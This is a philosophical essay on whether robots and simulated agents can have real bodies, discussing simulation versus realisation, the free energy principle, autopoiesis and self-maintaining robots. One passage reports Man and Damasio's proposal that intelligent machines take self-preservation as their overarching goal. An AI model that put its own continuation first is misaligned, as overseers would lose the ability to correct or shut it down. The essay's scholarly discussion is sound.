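The authors disagree about how good the objections are, and they accept that some could be classified in more than one way. The table gives their grades for three objections that bear on grain. The last column applies each objection to embodiment, which their framework does not cover.

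| Objection | Level | Degree | Force against an embodied robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological functions are too intertwined to separate (Cao, Godfrey-Smith, Seth) | implementation | 2 | strong if the robot must copy an animal closely, weak if it needs only the coarse role |
| Consciousness needs analogue processing | algorithm | 3 | weak, because a robot's charge and heat are not digital |
| Consciousness depends on the self-producing organisation of living things | implementation | 1 | depends on whether a body must be alive |

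Campero and colleagues mention mortal computation alongside Cao's argument, so it belongs with the degree 2 objections. They read Cao as claiming that the limits come from laws of nature and not only from technology, which would make her argument one of the stronger ones in that group. They don't classify Stapleton's argument, but it could probably support degree 2 at most, since she accepts other materials at a finer grain.

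The analogue objection has the highest grade of the three but the least force against a robot. It rules out only digital systems, and Campero and colleagues say it leaves open other hardware, including neuromorphic chips, which work more like nervous systems. Thompson's circuit is another example of a system the objection does not rule out, even though he evolved it on a chip designed for digital logic. He describes it as a continuous system because evolution used whatever the transistors happened to do.

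## Distinguishing a simulated body from a realised one

A programmer can in principle turn any description of a body, however detailed, into a computer model. A model of a rat might include its hormones, its blood sugar and the gases that spread through its tissues. The computer running the model might then have a body, or it might only hold a very detailed record of what a rat's body would do. In *Artificial consciousness*, Wiese (2024) discusses the philosopher John Searle's 1980 remark that a computer simulation of a rainstorm will not make us wet. Adding detail to the simulation might improve its forecast, but it still wouldn't produce rain.

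Kugele, Neemeh and colleagues give a similar example in *Virtually Impossible*, a paper on whether simulated humans are good models of real ones. Anyone who studied the hands of a nineteenth-century pocket watch for a few hours could write a short program that draws a matching watch on a screen. The real watch stops after several days unless someone winds it, but the drawn one keeps going. A programmer could add a rule that stops the drawn hands and a button marked "wind", but the drawn watch would still have no spring to run down.

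Seth distinguishes between simulating a mechanism, implementing it, and realising a property. Simulating a mechanism means describing it as a computation and running that computation on a digital computer. Implementing it means building something that reproduces more of its physical workings, for example with brain-like chips or engineered cells. The most faithful implementation would be a physically identical copy. A system realises a property, such as consciousness, if it actually has that property. The line between simulating and implementing is not sharp, since a model heart made from a rubber pump and coloured water both represents a heart and pumps liquid.

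It follows from these definitions that we can be sure a simulation of X is also X only if computation is enough for X. Computation is enough for multiplication, so a program that simulates a child multiplying 12 by 7 also multiplies the two numbers. It is not enough for digestion, which needs food. This rule covers only what a simulation guarantees. A computer simulating a fire may well warm the room, but it would also do so if it were simulating a snowfield, because the heat comes from running the computer.

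### Is regulation like calculation or like digestion?

Part of regulation is calculation. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a target to determine whether to turn on the heating, and a program that simulates a thermostat actually performs this calculation. But regulation also requires keeping something within a range, and simulating that doesn't achieve it, just as simulating digestion doesn't digest food. The program can't keep a room at 20 degrees unless someone connects it to a heater.

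Regulation, unlike digestion, isn't tied to a particular material. Seth treats digestion as a function that involves food by definition, whereas a regulated quantity can be a temperature, a pressure, a charge or a number in memory. A program that simulates a robot keeping its battery above 30 per cent doesn't regulate any charge, but it does keep a number above 30. The functionalist can therefore accept Searle's point about rain and still claim that the simulated robot regulates something.

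The definition of homeostasis limits this reply, because it requires the variable to stay within the range the system needs. Keeping a number above 30 counts as homeostasis only if the system needs it to be above 30. Showing that a program regulates a number doesn't settle whether anything depends on that number.

Seth accepts that physical robots could have real homeostasis and allostasis, because they need energy and have to keep their structure intact. They would lack autopoiesis, the continual production of one's own components that is typical of a living cell. He also grants that if computation were enough for consciousness, a virtual body should be enough as well. His doubts are about computation and consciousness, so they give little reason to deny that a robot regulates its battery.

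### One controller in three systems

The same program can regulate very different things. Suppose that a controller has a variable called E, which runs from 0 to 100. When E falls below 30, the controller drops its current task and looks for a way to raise E. When E passes 90, it goes back to work. An engineer installs this controller in three systems:

- In a warehouse robot, E is the reading on a battery gauge. The battery powers the motors and the computer that runs the controller.
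- In a simulated robot, E is a number in a simulated warehouse. The computer that runs the simulation and the controller is plugged into the mains.
- In a rationed program, E is a number that sets how much computing time the program receives. The operating system gives it E milliseconds in every 100. E falls steadily, and the program can raise it only by completing jobs for the operator.

| System | Regulated quantity | What happens when E reaches zero | Who or what made this matter |
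|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot | charge in a battery | the motors and the controller stop | the designer chose a battery, but physics makes an empty one useless |
| Simulated robot | a number in memory | the simulated robot stops, while its controller keeps running | the programmer, who wrote a rule to that effect |
| Rationed program | a number that sets its computing time | the program stops | the operator chose to ration it, but any program needs computing time |

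Somebody designed each of these systems, so the complaint that a need is not the machine's own applies to all three, but in different ways. The simulated robot could carry on with E at −500 if the programmer deleted one line, whereas the engineer can't delete the warehouse robot's need for electricity. Even if she plugged it into the mains, it would still need electricity.

The rationed program falls in between. If the operator lifted the ration, E would no longer affect whether the program ran, but the program would still need computing time. Similarly, a prisoner who is fed only if he works would still need food if the warden dropped that condition. The case for saying that the system regulates something it needs is therefore stronger for the rationed program than for the simulated robot, although both regulate a number.

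A critic can reply that computing time is more like an animal's food supply than its internal condition, and that E is more like a bank balance than blood sugar. The comparison with a bank balance seems fair. The critic might also object that stopping the program does it no harm, since the operator can restart it from exactly the same point. This objection applies equally to the warehouse robot, which works again as soon as someone charges it. The strength of the objection depends on whether a body must be able to die.

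Experiments on choice and learning would not distinguish the warehouse robot from the simulated one, because both have the same controller. A false low reading would send each to its charger. The simulated robot is like Butlin and colleagues' system with the idle energy measure. To tell the two robots apart, a tester has to prevent the controller from raising E and see what stops when E runs out.

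### The free energy principle and Wiese's four conditions

Wiese, writing about consciousness, offers a more general way to separate simulating something from being it. He assumes that the right computations are enough for consciousness in living organisms, but leaves open whether an artificial system performing them would need something more. To identify what that might be, he uses the free energy principle, a mathematical framework developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston.

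The principle applies to things that remain distinct from their surroundings. It divides the world into a system's internal states, the external states around it, and the sensory and active states through which the two affect each other. A system of this kind spends most of its time in a small number of characteristic conditions. Human beings, for instance, nearly always have a temperature close to 37 degrees. The surprisal of a condition is

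surprisal = −log p

where p is the probability of finding that kind of system in that condition. With natural logarithms, a condition with a probability of 0.99 has a surprisal of 0.01, and a condition with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a surprisal of 9.2. An organism has to keep its surprisal low to stay alive. Variational free energy is a quantity that is never lower than the surprisal and that depends only on the system's internal, sensory and active states. By keeping its free energy low, a system also tends to keep its surprisal low.

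Wiese needs only one consequence of the principle, which is that we can describe what happens inside an organism in two ways. We can describe its physical changes, or we can give a computational description, in which its internal states encode probabilities about the outside world and revise them roughly as Bayes's rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, would require. The physical description determines the computational one, but the reverse is not true, because very different physical processes could carry out the same computation. One of them might be a program running on an office computer.

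Researchers still argue about how many systems the principle covers. Wiese treats it as another way of describing processes that we already believe in, and he says that it doesn't by itself tell us how simulating consciousness differs from having it. He uses it to pick out four conditions that conscious organisms meet and most current computers do not:

- The implementation condition says that a system's particular hardware strongly constrains its computations. A chord on a guitar sounds the way it does partly because of that guitar, while a software synthesiser can imitate many instruments. Mortal computation is an example of this kind of constraint.
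- The energy condition says that the system's computations use relatively little energy. An organism performs them simply by keeping itself going, so they need no separate supply.
- The causal-flow condition says that the states in the computational description affect one another in the same pattern as the states in the physical description.
- The existential condition says that the system continues to exist partly because of the computations it performs.

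Wiese explains causal flow using the example of an ordinary computer. Most computers have a von Neumann architecture, in which a memory holds the data and instructions while a separate processor does the calculating. Suppose such a computer simulates a robot with a hot motor. In a real robot, the motor warms a thermometer, and the thermometer's signal changes the state of the controller. In the simulation, the motor's temperature, the thermometer's reading and the controller's state are all numbers in memory. The first number never acts directly on the others. The processor has to fetch it, calculate a new value for the thermometer and store the result, then do the same for the controller. Nothing in the real robot corresponds to these processing steps.

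### Why Wiese favours causal flow

Wiese doubts that artificial consciousness requires all four conditions. Consciousness may have evolved several times in animals with very different bodies, so whatever the body must contribute is probably general. Hardware also limits what an ordinary computer can calculate in a reasonable time, so a weak version of the implementation condition would not exclude computers. He also sees no reason to require energy efficiency, because it helps animals survive but a wasteful machine might still be conscious.

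The existential condition appeals to Wiese more, because a system that meets it has something at stake. A virtual agent doesn't meet it, since the computer running it would keep working whether or not the agent found its virtual food. But Wiese thinks the condition may be too strong. If consciousness required it, we could conclude from being conscious that we are not living in a computer simulation. He does not try to justify an assumption with such large consequences.

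Wiese defends causal flow with a thought experiment. In principle, surgeons could remove a person's brain, keep it alive in a vat and connect it to another body without changing its internal structure. They could do the same with a brain made of silicon chips. But if one ordinary computer simulates both a brain and its surroundings, the machine has no separate brain that they could remove and connect to a robot. Someone could copy the software into a robot, but that would leave the original hardware behind. Wiese admits he has no decisive answer to a critic who thinks copying the software is enough.

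In his other argument, Wiese contrasts consciousness with wetness. We can say that a simulated storm is wet for the agents inside the simulation and dry for us, but whether an agent is conscious doesn't seem to depend on point of view in this way. Wiese suggests asking instead whether the agent's hardware could interact with our world in the way that the agent interacts with its virtual one. He thinks it couldn't if the agent runs on an ordinary computer.

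### Applying the conditions to bodies

Some of this reasoning about consciousness also applies to embodiment. Bodies vary at least as much as minds do, so a strict implementation condition would exclude too much. Wasting energy is also no reason to deny that a robot has a body.

The argument about points of view applies less well to bodies than to consciousness. A video game character can, without paradox, have a body in the game but no body in the room where someone is playing it. The existential condition, however, is easier to accept for bodies, because denying that simulated people have bodies of their own is much less drastic than denying that they feel anything. The warehouse robot also meets something like this condition, since it would stop working if its calculations no longer took it to the charger.

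Causal flow is a poor test of embodiment when the hardware changes. The warehouse robot probably has an ordinary processor. Inside its controller, the numbers for charge and temperature affect each other only through that processor, so the controller does not meet the condition. But the battery still drives the motor, the motor heats the thermometer, and the controller's decisions affect both. If embodiment depends on regulation, an ordinary processor does not seem to prevent the robot from being embodied.

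Suppose an engineer moves the simulated robot onto less conventional hardware. Wiese notes that some hardware computes within the memory itself, which allows stored values to interact more directly. With a suitable layout, the number for the motor's temperature might act on the number for the thermometer without going through a separate processor. The simulation would then come closer to meeting the causal-flow condition, but there would still be no hot motor, and E would still not power anything.

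The engineer could also run the controller on one ordinary computer and the simulated warehouse on another, with a cable between them. She could later unplug the controller and connect it to a real robot without changing its internal structure, much as the surgeons do with the brain. Yet inside the controller, every number would still affect the others only through the processor. So a controller can pass the removal test without meeting the condition that the test is meant to support. Connecting the controller to a real robot would also greatly change what it regulates without changing its own causal structure.

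Wiese proposes causal flow only as a plausible requirement for consciousness and does not claim that meeting it is enough, so none of this refutes the proposal. For embodiment, it seems more useful to ask whether the regulated quantity affects how the machine that regulates it works, as the warehouse robot's charge does but the simulated robot's does not.

### Are virtual bodies real bodies?

Chalmers would object to treating the simulated robot's body as second-rate. Champagne (2024) sets out Chalmers's view in *The Virtual isn't Real* in order to attack it. For Chalmers, virtual objects are real digital objects. They exist, have effects and persist, at least to some extent, when nobody is looking. A virtual tree produces digital leaves, supports digital birds and causes experiences in the people who see it. He argues that how something relates to other things and people makes it the kind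 of thing it is, whatever its material. By this reasoning, the simulated robot would have a real digital body with a real digital battery.

Chalmers credits Douglas Hofstadter with a reply to Searle that supports this view. A simulated storm does not wet the programmers, but in a detailed enough simulation it would wet the simulated people. Whether we recognise it as a storm depends on whether we experience it from inside or outside the simulation.

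Seth answers that this reply assumes computation is enough for experience. If it isn't, the simulation contains no point of view from which anyone could feel the rain. That is a good answer about consciousness, but it is less effective about bodies. A simulated stone could also get wet, in the sense that the program records water on its surface, without anyone feeling anything. Much of a living body's regulation goes unfelt as well. A defender of virtual bodies can therefore leave experience out of the reply and say only that the simulated robot has a body in its simulated warehouse.

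This is true, but it may not matter much. A person can be rich in a game of Monopoly without being rich. Chess is different. Wiese points out that two virtual agents playing chess in a simulation really are playing chess, and that a person could take over from either of them. Chess consists of moves that follow rules, so computation is enough for it. To show that having a body is more like playing chess than like being rich, a defender of Chalmers would have to show that regulation matters even when nothing outside the simulation depends on it.

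Champagne thinks that virtual bodies leave out the most important part of the body. A user of virtual reality can see and handle a virtual glass of wine but gets no nourishment from it. He argues that virtual reality can reproduce the loop of perception and action, but not the loop of ingestion and excretion that supports it. In the film *The Matrix*, a character enjoys a simulated steak, but his real body still has to get its nutrients some other way, and even a brain in a vat would need sugar. According to Champagne, Chalmers accepts that eating is at best extremely limited in current virtual reality, but thinks this problem is probably temporary.

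As it stands, this argument is about human users, who have living bodies outside the simulation. A wholly simulated agent has no such body, but it runs on a computer that needs electricity. When the simulated robot reaches its virtual charger, it supplies no electricity to that computer. The rationed program, by contrast, earns computing time, which it needs to run. Champagne's point can therefore be adapted into a reasonable test, on which a virtual need is also a real one if what the agent takes in helps to run the agent.

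His claim that digital objects do not really affect one another is less convincing. He says that in virtual reality the computer stands between two events and makes it look as if one caused the other, just as two neighbours both get their electricity from the city and neither gets it from the other. The comparison works for pictures on a screen, since the picture of a punch doesn't cause the picture of a bruise, but it doesn't work for the numbers behind the pictures. Changing the number for the simulated motor's temperature changes what the simulated thermometer reads next, whereas switching off one house leaves the other lit. The influence passes through the processor, but many influences in living bodies are also indirect, such as the pancreas affecting the muscles through the blood.

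Champagne also points out that people can always reprogram the regularities of a virtual world, but not the laws of nature. This helps explain how the simulated robot differs from the warehouse robot, since the programmer could cancel the effects of an empty virtual battery by deleting a line of code. But the programmer's ability to do this doesn't show that the effects are unreal while the line is there. The operator could cancel the program's ration just as easily, but until she does, the program really will stop when E reaches zero.

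### Recursive embodied closure

In *Can artificial systems become conscious?*, Schilling and Krauss (2026) defend virtual bodies as part of a proposal about consciousness called recursive embodied closure. It holds that consciousness depends on a continuous loop in which thinking, bodily regulation, action and feedback from the environment keep changing one another. In their view, the loop matters more than what it is made of, so the body and the environment could be biological, robotic or entirely simulated.

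One of Schilling and Krauss's examples is a simulated fruit fly. Researchers reconstructed the wiring of the fly's nervous system and connected it to a virtual body in a virtual world, where the fly groomed itself and looked for food. Schilling and Krauss suggest that, if their assumptions are correct, the simulation may be one of the simplest candidates for studying minimal consciousness. They also warn that such results depend on how researchers model neural dynamics and biomechanics and how they judge success, and that researchers' expectations may affect how they interpret what they observe.

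Schilling and Krauss reply to Searle's kind of argument by saying that consciousness may not be like rain. Rain is a physical process that anyone can observe and measure, whereas consciousness is accessible only to the subject, so it may depend on how a system is organised internally. Whether or not this reply succeeds for consciousness, it counts against virtual bodies. Temperature, charge and damage are physical conditions that anyone with the right instrument can measure, and they have measurable effects, so by Schilling and Krauss's standard, regulating them is a physical process like rain.

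They argue more convincingly that a physical difference between a simulated process and the biological one does not by itself show that biology is necessary, because physically different processes can perform similar functions. This is correct, and it answers anyone who dismisses the warehouse robot simply because it isn't alive. It is a weaker defence of the simulated robot, because the objection there is that its E doesn't keep anything running, which is a difference in function as well as in material.

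Schilling and Krauss observe that people often confuse artificial physical systems with purely virtual ones. Even if a body need not be biological, it may still have to be physical. The prosthetic limbs and sensory implants they cite in support of artificial components are physical devices that interact with living tissue. They also mention Conway's Game of Life, a set of rules for switching the squares of a grid on and off, which produces the same patterns on a computer as on paper. A computation is enough to produce these patterns because they consist only of the results of the rules, but critics deny that a computation is enough to produce a body.

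Nobody has identified a biological mechanism that consciousness uniquely requires, but Schilling and Krauss accept that this does not prove that computation is enough. They also accept that the brain-in-a-vat thought experiment can't show that a simulated brain would be conscious, because it starts with a biological brain that already is.

They predict that disturbing an artificial system's internal variables should change its attention, choices and model of itself together, if those variables belong to that model. They also predict that physical and virtual bodies should produce similar signs of consciousness-related organisation when their interactions have functionally equivalent causal structures. Confirming either prediction would not establish that a virtual body is a real one, because people on both sides of the dispute would expect the warehouse robot and the simulated robot to respond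 alike to the same readings.

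## Whether regulation must sustain the system that does it

The warehouse robot's charge powers the controller that regulates that charge, and the simulated robot's charge does not. A critic can accept that difference and still deny that the warehouse robot has a body. People built its battery and will replace it when it wears out, and the robot does nothing to renew its gears or wiring. A rat, by contrast, constantly rebuilds itself from what it eats. The strongest demand in this debate is that a body must keep itself in existence through its own activity. By that standard, a machine that only manages parts that people make and maintain has no body.

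### Organisms that make themselves

The demand that regulation sustain the system that does it draws heavily on the work of the philosopher Hans Jonas. A rock can go on existing without doing anything, but an organism continually loses matter and has to replace it. In a line that Seth quotes, Jonas wrote that the organism "has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence". It must get new matter from outside, so it depends on the world around it and has to seek out what it needs. Jonas thought that an organism's concern for itself came from this dependence.

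The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela made the idea more precise with the concept of autopoiesis, the self-production that Seth thinks robots would lack. An autopoietic system has a network of processes that regenerates the system's parts and maintains a boundary between the system and its surroundings. In a living cell, metabolism makes the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemicals that metabolism needs. A car factory is allopoietic, which means it produces something other than itself.

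Later writers added precariousness, the condition of a system whose parts would break down if the activity that maintains them stopped. When a cell runs out of energy, its membrane starts to leak and its proteins decay until there is no cell left. A warehouse robot with a flat battery stays intact and works again once it is charged.

Things quite unlike organisms can sustain themselves, as a candle flame does by melting the wax that feeds it. Mossio and Bich (2014) argue that living things do more than this. An organism's activity helps to determine the conditions of its own existence through what they call closure, a network of constraints that depend on one another. A constraint is roughly a structure that channels a process, as blood vessels channel blood. The heart pumps blood through the vessels, and the vessels supply the heart's own muscle, so each helps to keep the other working,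 whereas a flame has no comparable network of parts.

Mossio and Bich conclude that biological organisation is directed towards an end in its own right. Others who start from autopoiesis are less sure. *Living systems* compares Maturana's approach with the enactive approach, which Varela helped to found and which treats cognition as part of how living things keep themselves going. It reports that the two approaches differ on whether we need to describe organisms in terms of purpose and value. So even if a system makes itself, it would take a further argument to show that anything matters to it.

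### Whether a robot's goals are its own

The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo brought these ideas into robotics. In 2000 he evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot towards lights. A network's connections changed only when a node's activity left a set range, and evolution favoured networks that both reached the lights and kept their nodes within range. Di Paolo then swapped the robot's left and right light sensors. At first the robot turned away from the lights, but its connections kept changing until it approached them again, even though no robot had had its sensors swapped during evolution.

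Disturbing the robot's behaviour also disturbed something inside it, and correcting one tended to correct the other. This is an impressive kind of homeostasis, but in 2003 Di Paolo argued that a robot of the usual kind cares about what it does only in a figurative sense. Sensing and moving in a closed loop, where each affects the other, is necessary for having purposes but not enough.

Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, suggests that the thing that maintains itself need not be a whole organism. He explains a cognitive system's identity by its autonomy, which he defines as operational closure, meaning that its processes form a network in which each depends on others. He then asks whether a habit could be autonomous in this way. Each time someone walks to work by the river, she strengthens the habit, which makes her more likely to go that way again. If habits qualify,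 self-maintenance doesn't require making material parts, and a robot could achieve some of it without a metabolism.

Froese and Ziemke's *Enactive artificial intelligence* (2009) built on Di Paolo's argument, partly in answer to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Dreyfus thought that things could be significant for a machine only if its program included a model of a body very much like ours, and that nobody had any chance of building one. Froese and Ziemke agreed that such a detailed model was out of reach, but they didn't think it would help much, because blindly copying a body would not explain why having that body makes things matter. They wanted to find the simplest conditions under which an artificial agent would have its own point of view.

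Froese and Ziemke distinguish goals that a system generates from goals that somebody imposes on it. The computer scientist Stan Franklin had written that every autonomous agent, even a thermostat, has a single concern, which is what to do next. Froese and Ziemke reply that the thermostat's agenda belongs to its designer. They say the same of a robot designed by Domenico Parisi, which had two extra inputs that stood for hunger and thirst. The inputs affected what the robot did, but to say that it wanted a drink would be a metaphor at best. Adding a "value" system of this kind only complicates the rule that turns sensor signals into movements. Researchers in embodied AI had hoped to explain how symbols get their meaning by giving machines bodies. They now had to explain what made those bodies matter to the machines, which Froese and Ziemke call the "body grounding problem".

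The point about complicated rules is weaker than it seems, because leptin also changes how a rat's brain turns sensory signals into movements, and nobody concludes that the rat's hunger is a metaphor. If the rat and Parisi's robot differ, it must be because a rat that ignores its hunger will eventually waste away, while the robot could ignore its hunger input indefinitely. The argument therefore depends on self-maintenance.

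It is also an argument about meaning. A functionalist can agree that the warehouse robot has no point of view and still say that it has a body in the sense that it regulates its internal condition. Froese and Ziemke would probably answer that this is not the interesting kind of body. To settle that, the two sides would have to agree on why they wanted to know whether the robot was embodied.

### Seth's case, from perception to cells

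Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living systems, though perhaps not all of them, are conscious. The name comes from John Searle, who used it for a somewhat different claim about how conscious states relate to the brain. Seth's positive case for the view runs roughly as follows:

1. The brain perceives by prediction. It guesses what is causing its sensory signals, and corrects the guess when the signals don't match.
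2. Perceiving the inside of the body is mainly for control. Here a prediction can act as a target that the body then moves towards. When a person stands up, for example, her blood pressure rises for a moment, which stops her from fainting.
3. Control is for survival. Seth suggests that the need to regulate the body may be what drove the evolution of predictive perception in general.
4. Self-maintenance goes all the way down. Even a single neuron is constantly repairing itself while it exchanges signals with its neighbours.
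5. Conscious experience reflects all this. Emotions feel good or bad because they help to control the body, and beneath every other experience there may be a basic, formless feeling of being alive.

The free energy principle is supposed to connect the first step with the fourth. Wiese uses it to distinguish simulating from being, and Seth uses it to link metabolism with perception. Surprisal measures how unlikely a system's present condition is, and its average over a long period is the system's entropy. A system that divides its time equally between two conditions averages 0.69, while one that divides its time equally among a thousand averages 6.9. Living things have to keep their entropy low because, as Seth puts it, there are many more ways of being mush than of being alive. He suggests that a cell holding itself together and a brain correcting its predictions may in some physical sense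 be the same process, though he acknowledges that people still argue about what this equivalence means.

The fifth step is only about consciousness, and Seth says his positive arguments apply specifically to consciousness, not to everything the brain does. The second, third and fourth steps are also relevant to bodies, since they describe how animals regulate themselves and what the regulation is for. But they don't show that a system which regulates itself for some other reason, or only at one level, has no body. Seth also leaves open whether something not based on carbon could be alive in the relevant way.

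Amanda Sharkey, who works on robot ethics, holds that sentience occurs in strongly embodied, living things and not in robots, because living bodies and artificial systems are fundamentally different. Her conclusion is about sentience, and it would exclude robots from embodiment only if embodiment always required a living body of this strong kind.

### Robots with something to lose

Some researchers propose designing machines whose self-regulation sustains them. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, complain that people usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They think an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have self-preservation as its overarching goal. They propose building robots from soft materials and designing them on the principles of homeostasis. They expect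 such machines to work better across a range of environments and to have equivalents of feelings.

According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, Man and Damasio complain that designers have not given existing robots a way to represent their own internal state so that they could experience it. *Artificial consciousness: the missing ingredient for ethical AI?* (Chella, 2023) describes how their proposal might work. A disturbance that pushed the robot away from its stable state would come with a negative feeling, and one that brought it back would come with a positive one. This is close to Keramati and Gutkin's theory of reward, with the word "feeling" added. Man and Damasio say only that such machines might acquire something akin to feelings under certain conditions. The robot's vulnerability is relevant to embodiment whether or not it ever has feelings.

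Sims (2022), in *Self-Concern Across Scales*, tries to say what vulnerability would need to involve. He imagines a machine that correctly identifies threatening dogs 99 per cent of the time but does nothing to avoid being bitten. It lacks what he calls self-concern, the tendency of a system to bring about states in which it can go on maintaining itself. Self-concern requires no self-awareness, and Sims thinks bacteria have it. He argues that living things could not have it without these features, though the features may not be enough:

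- **Controlled energy traffic.** The system seeks out energy and directs how it uses that energy to maintain and make itself.
- **Surfaces that carry two kinds of information.** A change in a skin or membrane depends both on what is touching it and on the condition it is in.
- **Common fate.** The parts help to keep the whole going, and they rely on the whole for their own upkeep.

The part about surfaces explains the interest in soft robots. Soft material springs back after being pressed, and if a patch takes longer than usual to recover, the robot can treat the delay as a sign of damage. Engineers have put strain-sensing fibres into self-healing materials so that a controller can detect where they are damaged. A soft robot can detect damage and move away in time to limit it. Steel and stone also decay, but usually so slowly that nothing a robot did in the next few minutes would make much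 difference.

Sims proposes microbial fuel cells as the robot's energy source. Bacteria in the cell digest substances such as acetate or glucose and pass electrons to an electrode, which supplies the robot with electricity. If the robot stays where the bacteria can feed, it keeps both them and itself going. Sims suggests that self-concern in the bacteria might produce self-concern in the whole robot, but it is hard to see why it would. A horse cares about its own survival, but that does not give the cart it pulls a body. The robot and its bacteria depend on each other for energy, but the bacteria do not repair the robot's worn gears.

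More recent machines do more to supply themselves with energy and parts. In 2025 the Chinese company UBTech showed a humanoid robot, the Walker S2, that can change its own batteries. That year Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Columbia University also described robots made of bar-shaped modules that join together with magnets. These robots can grow by taking in more modules and can shed broken ones, a process the researchers call robot metabolism. One of them used an extra module as a kind of walking stick.

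Both machines weaken the original complaint because they fit the new part themselves, but someone else still has to make it. Sims drew the same distinction for self-replicating robots, which at the time of his paper could assemble copies of themselves from supplied materials but could not produce those materials.

### Is vulnerability enough?

Vulnerability isn't enough without regulation, since a wine glass is vulnerable too. The source of the vulnerability also seems to matter. Suppose an engineer fits the simulated robot's computer with a device that destroys the processor if the number E ever reaches zero. The controller's existence now depends on keeping E up, but it would be strange to say that the device has given the machine a body. The machine would work just as well if she removed it. An overheated motor, by contrast, will fail without any added device. So vulnerability is a more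 persuasive sign of embodiment when it comes from how the system works than when a designer has added it as a penalty.

Being able to stop and restart unharmed can't be what disqualifies a robot from being embodied. A stricter critic will say that this ability keeps even a hot motor from being precarious in the full sense, but some animals can survive something similar. A tardigrade, a tiny animal common in moss, can dry out until it has almost no detectable metabolism, and revive years later when it gets wet. While it is dry, it does nothing to keep itself in existence, yet nobody would say that it has no body. The critic can correctly reply that the tardigrade is precarious during its active life, and that a robot's on-and-off existence does not match this.

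The remaining demand is that a system should make its own parts. Sims points out that a system needs to do this only if its parts wear out, at least on short timescales. An extremely durable robot would need to do it less than a rat would. It seems odd to count durability against the robot, although Jonas might say that a thing with no need to renew itself has no reason to care.

Anyone who requires self-production also has to say how much is enough, since no animal makes itself from scratch. People can't make nine of the amino acids in their proteins and have to get them from food. Adults don't regrow tooth enamel, and mature red blood cells can't make new proteins. A person who eats ready-made amino acids still makes far more of their own body than a robot that picks up ready-made modules, but the difference is one of degree.

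Self-production also does not guarantee a body in the sense that matters for minds. Surgeons can keep a donated kidney alive for hours in a machine that pumps fluid through it. Its cells continue to make their own parts, yet the kidney does not attend to anything, learn or choose. A critic could consistently require both self-production and the regulatory role, but would then have to explain what self-production adds to a system that already fills that role.

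### People on life support

Medicine offers a better test than imaginary robots, because many people depend on machines for part of their regulation. A person whose kidneys have failed may spend about four hours, three times a week, connected to a dialysis machine that removes waste and excess water from her blood. A ventilator pushes air into the lungs of someone whose muscles can't draw it in. A pacemaker sends an electrical pulse when the heart's own beat is too slow. Its battery eventually runs down, and a surgeon replaces the device with one that other people have built.

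All of these people are embodied, as is the person with the insulin pump. If a body had to keep itself in existence by its own activity alone, many of them would have lost their bodies when treatment started, and a patient who recovered would have regained hers. That is a good reason to reject the requirement as it stands. The table compares this requirement with two weaker versions.

| System | Its own activity is enough to keep it going, given ordinary supplies | Its activity helps to keep it going | It continually makes many of its own parts |
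|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy rat | yes | yes | yes |
| Person on dialysis | no | yes | yes |
| Warehouse robot | no, people have to service it | yes, by charging and avoiding heat | no |
| Robot that replaces its own modules | only until something fails that it cannot replace | yes | no, it only fits them |
| Dried tardigrade | no | no | not until it revives |

The version in the middle column is close to what Mossio and Bich say about living things, since they require only that an organism's activity contribute to its conditions of existence. It correctly includes the patient, but it also includes the warehouse robot unless the critic adds Mossio and Bich's closure condition. The version in the last column includes the patient and excludes the robot, which is presumably why critics like it.

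However, the patient passes that version because of her living cells, not because of the work her kidneys used to do. A machine that can't make its own parts now does that work, keeping the salt and water in her blood within range. So a device can regulate a body without making itself, even if the body has to make itself.

The critic can reasonably answer that dialysis counts as bodily regulation because the patient's body would break down without it, and that the machine matters only because the patient depends on it. I think the demand is best restated as the claim that regulation belongs to a body when it protects something that would break down without it, regardless of who makes the parts.

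On that reading, the warehouse robot's temperature regulation qualifies more clearly than its battery regulation, because overheating may permanently damage the motor, while running out of charge only stops the robot. A critic who finds this too generous could require a whole network of parts that depend on one another for their upkeep. The robot has a little of this, since the controller protects the motor and the motor carries the controller to its charger. A rat has far more, but by this requirement the difference between them is one of degree.

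A defender of this requirement could also say that the patient counts as embodied because she belongs to a kind of animal that normally regulates itself. But then whether she has a body would depend, strangely, on how other people's kidneys work.

### Is self-maintenance special to life?

In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner supports Seth's project but doubts that most of the properties Seth discusses are unique to living things. Engineers already use predictive processing in AI systems and build hardware that works in continuous time, and Hinton proposed mortal computation with industry in mind. Kleiner expects engineers to adopt self-maintenance too if it proves useful.

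He thinks this leaves biological naturalists with an uncomfortable choice. They can tie consciousness to a definite property, which an artificial system may soon have, or they can keep changing their criterion so that it only reflects what machines currently lack.

Kleiner's own solution starts from Putnam, who defined the capacity for pain by a formal description of a machine that moves between states with certain probabilities. Kleiner widens this to any mathematical description. Biological naturalism is then true if no such description captures what makes an organism capable of pain, and likewise for other experiences. If it is true, engineers could not make something conscious by design, since they generally need a description of what they are building.

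The choice Kleiner describes also applies to bodies, but it is less uncomfortable there, because someone who thinks a body must maintain itself can agree that a machine which really did so would have one. Seth takes a similar line about consciousness, which he thinks might be possible in machines that were in some relevant sense alive. The temptation to fill gaps is a greater danger. A critic who asked for energy-seeking, then self-repair, then self-production, adding each requirement once machines had met the last, would not be defending a theory of bodies. Kleiner's definition would not help her, because an engineer could in principle build something that fits the description "makes and maintains its own parts".

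In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) also welcomes biological naturalism but wants to separate it from Seth's theory of prediction. A male funnel-web spider can live for years in his den, catching whatever walks past, but to mate he has to leave and will meet many surprises. A spider that always chose the less surprising option would stay home and leave no offspring. Similarly, a coral releases its eggs or sperm into the sea and never finds out whether it chose a good moment, so acting well cannot make its later sensations easier to predict.

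Seth has replied to earlier arguments of this kind that organisms must let some things change so that others can stay the same. Godfrey-Smith answers that reproduction isn't about keeping anything the same. His target is prediction, but the spider is also a problem for the strongest demand about bodies, that a body is whatever works to keep itself in existence. The spider's body is built for a journey that may well kill him, and under that definition the journey makes no sense as something a body does. A defender can say that bodies mostly maintain themselves and sometimes do other things. That is true, but it makes self-maintenance sound more like a typical function of bodies than a definition of them.

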